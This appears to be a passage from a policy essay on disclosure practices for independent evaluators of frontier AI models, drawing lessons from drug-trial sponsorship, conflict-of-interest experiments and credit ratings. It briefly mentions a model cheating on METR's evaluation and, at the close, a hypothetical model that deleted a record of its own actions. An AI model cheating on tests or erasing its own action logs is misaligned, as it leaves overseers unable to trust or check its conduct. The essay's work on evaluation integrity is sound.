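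The second row follows ISED, which recommends that evaluators who cannot release their test data explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps add similar made-up examples. Readers can then judge whether the test was reasonable without learning anything dangerous.

ISED also distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and from developers, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator can therefore withhold a passage from the public but share it with others. Naming the recipient in the statement gives readers some reassurance, particularly if the recipient is free to disagree publicly, but less if the developer is the only recipient.

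A disclosure statement is more useful if it also says who decided that a fact was too sensitive to publish. SecureBio withholds biological information that belongs to a set category of dangerous material or that the people it consults in universities, civil society and government advise against publishing. A developer that decides alone may judge a fact dangerous partly because the fact is embarrassing. "The developer considered this passage dangerous, and we agreed" is therefore more informative than "We removed dangerous information". Saying that the evaluator disagreed would be even more informative.

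Sometimes even describing how withheld results affect the conclusions would reveal sensitive information. If an evaluator writes that the withheld results are much worse than the published ones, an attacker would learn that the model has a serious weakness and might look for it. In that case, the evaluator can limit its published conclusion to what the public evidence supports. Instead of "The model is safe for medical use", it could write, "The model passed the tests described here. We draw no conclusion about other uses." This reveals nothing about the withheld results and avoids reassuring readers with a claim the evaluator does not believe.

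A harder case arises when the contract does not allow the evaluator to say that a limit exists, as may happen under OpenAI's excerpts. If the developer refuses, before signing, to permit even one agreed sentence, the evaluator still has some choices:

- It can publish a general policy that applies to all its work, as SecureBio does. A rule such as "We never accept contracts that let a developer change our conclusions" tells readers about every report without revealing the terms of a particular contract. The evaluator must then turn down work that would break the rule.
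- It can do the work but avoid calling it independent. This at least prevents the report from claiming more than the contract allows.
- It can decline the project, which protects its reputation but may leave the model without any outside test.

The best choice depends on the risk. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a confidential test that leads the developer to fix a problem may be worth doing even if the public never hears about it. Confidentiality is much harder to justify if the developer mainly wants a favourable quotation for its launch.

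Developers may also refuse to give an evaluator the information. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that when a company withholds access without a good reason, auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the gap against the company's claim, as auditors in other fields do. An evaluator might write, "The developer says its filters block 99% of attacks but would not show us the results. We have given this figure no weight." The developer should have a chance to explain its refusal before publication, since it may have a reason the evaluator had not considered.

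### When to write each part

An evaluator that leaves the whole statement until the end will write it knowing the results. It may then remember a short test as adequate because the results look convincing, or say it never seriously wanted to test a model it was refused access to. Taking notes before testing makes such distortions less likely.

| When | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Before contacting developers | The candidate models, and the rule for choosing them |
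| Before signing | Payment, free use, the developer's power over publication, and the sentence that will describe it |
| Before testing | Staff interests, the access promised, the versions to test, and what result would support each conclusion |
| During testing | Changes to access, new versions, discarded settings and stopped tests, each with its date |
| When the developer returns the draft | Every removal or change it requested, its reason, and what the evaluator did |
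| Just before publication | New staff interests, withdrawals, findings left out, and the effect of each gap |
| After publication | Corrections, and changes that make the results out of date |

Several of the proposals support this approach through preregistration, which means fixing a study's plan before collecting the data. The international network describes a demanding version, in which evaluators draft the report of the results before they start setting up the model. This draft has blanks for the scores, but it can already contain most of the disclosure statement, because the evaluator knows who is paying and who can review the text. The guidelines on randomized trials also call for disclosing funding and conflicts both at preregistration and in the final report.

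Plans will still change, because it may be difficult to predict every kind of access that an evaluator will need (Charnock et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An evaluator should add dated changes to its record and leave the original entries in place. Readers learn much more from "The developer promised 12 working days on April 3 and reduced this to eight on April 20" than from "We had eight working days". If the developer had a good reason, such as a security problem, the record can include it.

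Charnock and colleagues also note that agreements can include rules for storing, deleting and reviewing the evaluator's notes, and warn that too much control by the developer could damage the assessment's independence. An evaluator that works on the developer's computers could lose its only record of the access terms when the project ends. It should agree with the developer at the start that it may keep its own copy of the facts needed for the disclosure statement, even if it must return everything else.

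Publishing the early record is the simplest way to show that nobody rewrote it, but confidentiality may rule this out. The evaluator can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one word in the file produces a different code, and the code does not reveal the text. *IBIB* (2026), by Iterate.ai's staff, uses this method to lock the questions and answers in its test of office tasks. A regulator who later receives an evaluator's confidential record can recalculate the code to confirm that the file has not changed. The code cannot show that the original record was complete or truthful, and it is of little use if no outsider sees the file.

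Feedback on the draft should be recorded separately, because small changes are easy to forget. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends documenting a company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record so that readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditors replied. The evaluator could keep a simple list of the original wording, each requested change and what it decided. Even if the evaluator can't publish the list, it can use it to check a sentence such as "The developer's comments did not change our conclusions."

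A disclosure statement can also become inaccurate after publication. A developer might release a different version from the one tested, or later hire the evaluator's lead researcher. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends stating the conditions under which findings remain valid, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion. Evaluators should add such updates, with dates, to the original report, since someone who finds the report later may never see a separate announcement.

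## Whether disclosure works, and what else could reduce the pressure

Even a complete disclosure statement can fail, because readers may ignore it and the developer still has influence over the evaluator. The evidence on this from medicine is better than the evidence from AI, because drug companies have paid for tests of their own products for decades and researchers have measured how those tests differ from others.

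### Company money and favourable results

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compares drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion that favoured the product, though the reviewers rated the evidence for that figure as low quality.

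The reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored studies and the others on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so weak methods don't explain the gap. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the sponsors' influence was probably in how the conclusions were worded.

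Cochrane attributes the pattern to bias, but it could also arise because companies pay mainly for studies of products they already expect to succeed. The ratio cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The lesson for AI evaluators is that a sound method does not rule out a sponsor's influence, so they should disclose their funding as well as their methods. The figure of 1.27 does not apply to AI, because a drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, while an AI developer may want its model to score high on coding and low on hacking.

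Openness about methods may not change much either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. They did so in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample, since doctors have more reason to cite trials of treatments that work.

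### Missing drug trials

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's research group compared reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The group could measure missing results because a company that wants approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials.

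| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The group could not tell whether companies and authors had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

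Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up covering 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six others were never published, and one article combined the remaining two and reported a positive result. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration almost disappeared when the researchers counted only clearly approved doses. The improvement is encouraging, though four drugs are a small sample.

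Combining a trial with others makes it easy to hide a bad result in a published article. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* finds that, of the 74 older trials, 32 had no article of their own, but 23 of those had appeared in articles that pooled several trials. Among trials published only in this way, just 22% had their own result on the original question reported. An AI developer could similarly hide a model's bad failure on one safety test by reporting an average over ten. An evaluator that writes "we left out no findings" should therefore check that no finding is hidden in an average.

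Selective publication misleads readers about AI just as it does about drugs, but the 32% figure does not carry over. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the FDA's file. To count private variants on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues had to prompt anonymous models to identify their developers. A developer can run an AI test in an afternoon and discard the result, which is much harder with a drug trial. However, outsiders can cheaply repeat many tests once a model is on sale.

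### What trial registration changed

Researchers register a trial by recording its plan in a public database, ideally before the trial begins. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease supported by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later.

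All of the later teams had registered their trials before publication, while none of the earlier teams had. Registration required researchers to name their main measure in advance. They found a benefit on some other heart-related measure in 12 of the 25 later trials, so they could have reported success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the main measure afterwards.

This is suggestive, but other changes around 2000, including a shortage of effective new drugs, could also have contributed. Research on cancer drugs points the other way. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials were about as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug. Registered trials actually favoured it slightly more often, which the paper suggests may be because companies registered promising trials early.

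Turner and colleagues think that registration and reporting rules played a major part in the improvement for antidepressants, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to it anyway. They also say the US reporting law is weakly enforced, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Disclosure could also change how the person with the conflict of interest behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value.

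Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of the estimators in their groups read a note disclosing this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gained from accuracy | Adviser gained from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gained from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
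| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but estimators moved only about $2.50 further from it, so their errors grew. The fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A limitation of the experiment is that even honest advisers guessed low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, reported a second experiment that used house prices, which people judged more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it,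 and estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) discusses two possible reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that a warning gives them permission to be biased. The evidence for the second reason is stronger. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead people who had been warned, whereas expecting a discount made some advisers exaggerate and others hold back.

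Later work found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help someone estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could refuse the payment that created the conflict. Requiring disclosure reduced the share who accepted it from 63% to 33%, and the average exaggeration from 62 dots to eight.

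AI evaluators can refuse a fee or sell shares, but they cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Disclosure rules may therefore do more to reduce financial conflicts than to reduce dependence on access.

Professional standards may help too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce or increase bias, depending on whether people think clients' interests or their own come first in that setting. Disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers.

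Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favourable to disclosure made dishonesty too obvious. In several of them, advisers knew the right answer and had to lie to profit, whereas a doctor with a consulting contract may sincerely believe in the company's drug. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, an interest that a financial disclosure form would not reveal, but the criticism fits AI evaluation well. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and an honest evaluator could have preferred either method.

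Experiments have given mixed results on whether disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to build. Cain and Banker cite one in which it did. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers who were building a reputation showed little bias until the researchers introduced disclosure, which led to biased advice that was hard to detect. An AI evaluator also has to protect its reputation with both readers and developers, and readers may value a harsh report that makes developers wary.

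All these experiments involve private advice for small sums, whereas an AI evaluator publishes its work and rivals can sometimes check it. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that disclosure makes an evaluator more careful, but they can't show whether disclosure would make an evaluation worse, or by how much.

### Three objections to disclosure

An evaluator that is frank about these pressures may lose its access. If it discloses that the developer could have blocked its report, the developer may next time choose an evaluator that discloses less, and the public would then lose the test as well as the disclosure. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with developers affected its work. Readers may also trust a frank evaluator less. In a role-play that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people trusted a doctor less after he disclosed a financial interest, although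 his advice was identical.

METR's experience is somewhat reassuring. It disclosed OpenAI's approval right in November 2025 and June 2026, and OpenAI gave it closer access that summer. But METR is well known, so dropping it would attract attention. A small evaluator that lost access might never tell anyone. The risk of losing access would be lower if all evaluators disclosed the same facts in the same words, because a developer could not escape the disclosure by switching evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from such terms.

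Readers also cannot tell how much to discount a result, and even experts may not discount it at all. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of a fictitious drug. Learning that industry had funded the trial did not change how reliable they thought the results were. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* likewise found no evidence of a large effect on family doctors' confidence.

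Knowing the average bias would not solve this problem. For individual antidepressants, publication inflated the effect by between 11% and 69%. A reader who corrected every published effect for the average of 32% would reduce an effect of 100 to 76. That would be too low for the least inflated drug, whose true figure would be 90, and too high for the most inflated, whose true figure would be 59.

A good disclosure statement gives specific facts, so readers don't have to guess how much to discount the results. For example, readers who learn that the developer removed the results behind a conclusion know they cannot check it, and a statistician who learns that the developer tested nine variants can estimate the effect of luck. A second evaluation by someone without the conflict of interest would help more, although Loewenstein and colleagues found that people used a second opinion properly only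 in near-perfect conditions, such as when they received both opinions together and the conflicted one was clearly biased.

Disclosure can also work when readers ignore it. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the benefits of public disclosure in areas such as health and safety have come more from changes by the disclosing organisations than by readers. An evaluator that must publish its donors' ties may decline their money.

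The remaining objection is that disclosure may replace reform, because it costs little and lets everyone keep their existing arrangements. Cain and Banker think this may be its most consequential drawback, and Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of only revealing them. Accounting is a cautionary example. In 2000, US regulators made audit firms reveal what clients paid them and for which services. Enron, which also paid its auditor large consulting fees, collapsed the next year. Reforms separating auditing from consulting followed.

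The order of events fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that disclosure delayed the reform. Without disclosure, people may not know what needs reforming. Outsiders can criticise OpenAI's approval terms because OpenAI published them. An evaluator can reduce the risk that disclosure delays reform by writing, "We accepted this approval right because we could not get access without it", which presents the arrangement as a problem still to solve.

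### Credit ratings and rules on payment

Credit rating agencies show why disclosing a payment may not be enough. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay debts, and the issuer of a bond usually pays for its rating. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, firms could hire and fire the agencies that rated their mortgage-backed securities. Investors could easily find out who paid, yet agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so payment was not the only cause.

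Banning pay that depends on the result, as Apollo Research does, would not remove this pressure, because the issuer could still choose a more generous agency next time.

Letting issuers choose which ratings to publish can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three equally good agencies score a bond, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. An issuer that publishes only the highest score gains 8.5 points on average. A developer that tests three equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score gains the same amount if the random errors are the same size. A rule on payment should therefore also require developers to name every evaluator they approached and disclose any preliminary results.

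Having users pay for ratings is difficult because anyone can read a published rating without paying. AI customers would face the same problem with evaluations. Alternatively, an independent body could choose the rating agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study this option for complex securities. The commission published its study in 2012 but did not create such a system, which suggests that it is hard to take this choice away from those who pay, even after a crisis.

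AI evaluators may be more exposed than rating agencies, since a large agency that loses one client has thousands of others.

### Four ways to change the incentives

The table compares four remedies. None of them removes every pressure.

| Remedy | Who proposes it | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled assessment fund | Koivula and Tlaie | One developer's control over an evaluator's income | Dependence on access | Roughly $10 million to $50 million per large developer |
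| Assigned evaluators | Koivula and Tlaie, as part of the fund | A developer's power to pick a lenient evaluator | The developer's power to refuse access | Time for new evaluators to learn each developer's systems |
| Access required by law | Illinois, through compulsory audits; *Frontier AI Auditing*, for government purchases | Much of the fear that a harsh report will end access | Pressure over payment, and grudging cooperation | Security risks, and a regulator able to enforce the law |
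| Advance registration | The international network of government institutes, and the guidelines on randomized trials | Freedom to change or drop a test unnoticed after seeing the result | Pressure over payment, access and wording | Extra planning, and some risk of revealing secrets |

**A pooled fund and assigned evaluators.** Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose in Tech Policy Press a fund to which developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The plan also includes a protected channel for reporting interference, as well as penalties for companies that retaliate.

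With such a fund, an evaluator that criticised one developer would not lose that developer's fee. But the contributors as a group might prefer mild assessments, and could threaten to leave if the fund were voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding, which would make the independence of the nonprofit's board especially important. Philanthropic donations could reduce the fund's reliance on developers.

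Rotating evaluators means losing some of their knowledge of a developer's systems. An evaluator with that knowledge can find problems that a newcomer would miss, though it may also have become friendly with the staff. In a small field, the fund might have only two or three qualified evaluators for a given risk, and one could have a conflict of interest. The fund could also favour certain evaluators, so it would need to publish its reasons for each choice.

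*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a further check, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Evaluators, who at present mostly risk losing access by being too harsh, would then also risk losing accreditation by being too lenient.

Neither remedy would have changed much for the hypothetical nonprofit that softened its summary in the hope of testing the next model, because the developer could still have refused it access.

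**Access required by law.** A legal right to test the next model would remove most of that nonprofit's reason for caution. Compulsory audits like those planned in Illinois protect a particular evaluator only if the developer cannot replace it after a harsh report. California's reporting law does not give evaluators access. Legal protection for testers would mainly help with models already on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. A developer could avoid this narrower requirement by giving up government customers.

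Researchers could uncover the missing antidepressant trial results only because companies had to give them to the FDA. But the FDA had the results of all 74 trials while doctors were reading journals in which 94% of trials looked successful. A law that lets a regulator see test results won't inform the public unless someone is also required to publish them.

Compulsory access would also let more people see sensitive information, and a developer could comply slowly or provide as little as the law allows. The law would need to specify which version of the model evaluators get, the minimum time they have with it, and which safeguards the developer must switch off. These details go out of date quickly, so a regulator might have to revise them every year. Governments could also use the power to compel access mainly against foreign companies or political opponents.

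**Advance registration.** A registry entry for an AI test could record the model, the tasks, the number of attempts, the main measure and a promise to publish the result. Turner and colleagues favour a stronger version called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and makes a preliminary publication decision before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

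Registration takes little effort, but it would probably work less well for developers' own tests than for drug trials. A developer could run a test privately, see a good result, then register the test and run it again. An outside evaluator that registers before getting access to an unreleased model cannot easily do this.

A public registry entry could reveal an unreleased model or help a developer prepare for the questions. The evaluator could instead give the registry a sealed copy and publish it with the results. If the developer cancels the test, the registry could publish the entry after a fixed delay, so that readers still learn that a test was planned.

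Evaluators also need the freedom to investigate surprises. The invented nonprofit could not have planned for a model that deleted a record of its own actions. It should be able to report the deletion, labeled as an unplanned finding.
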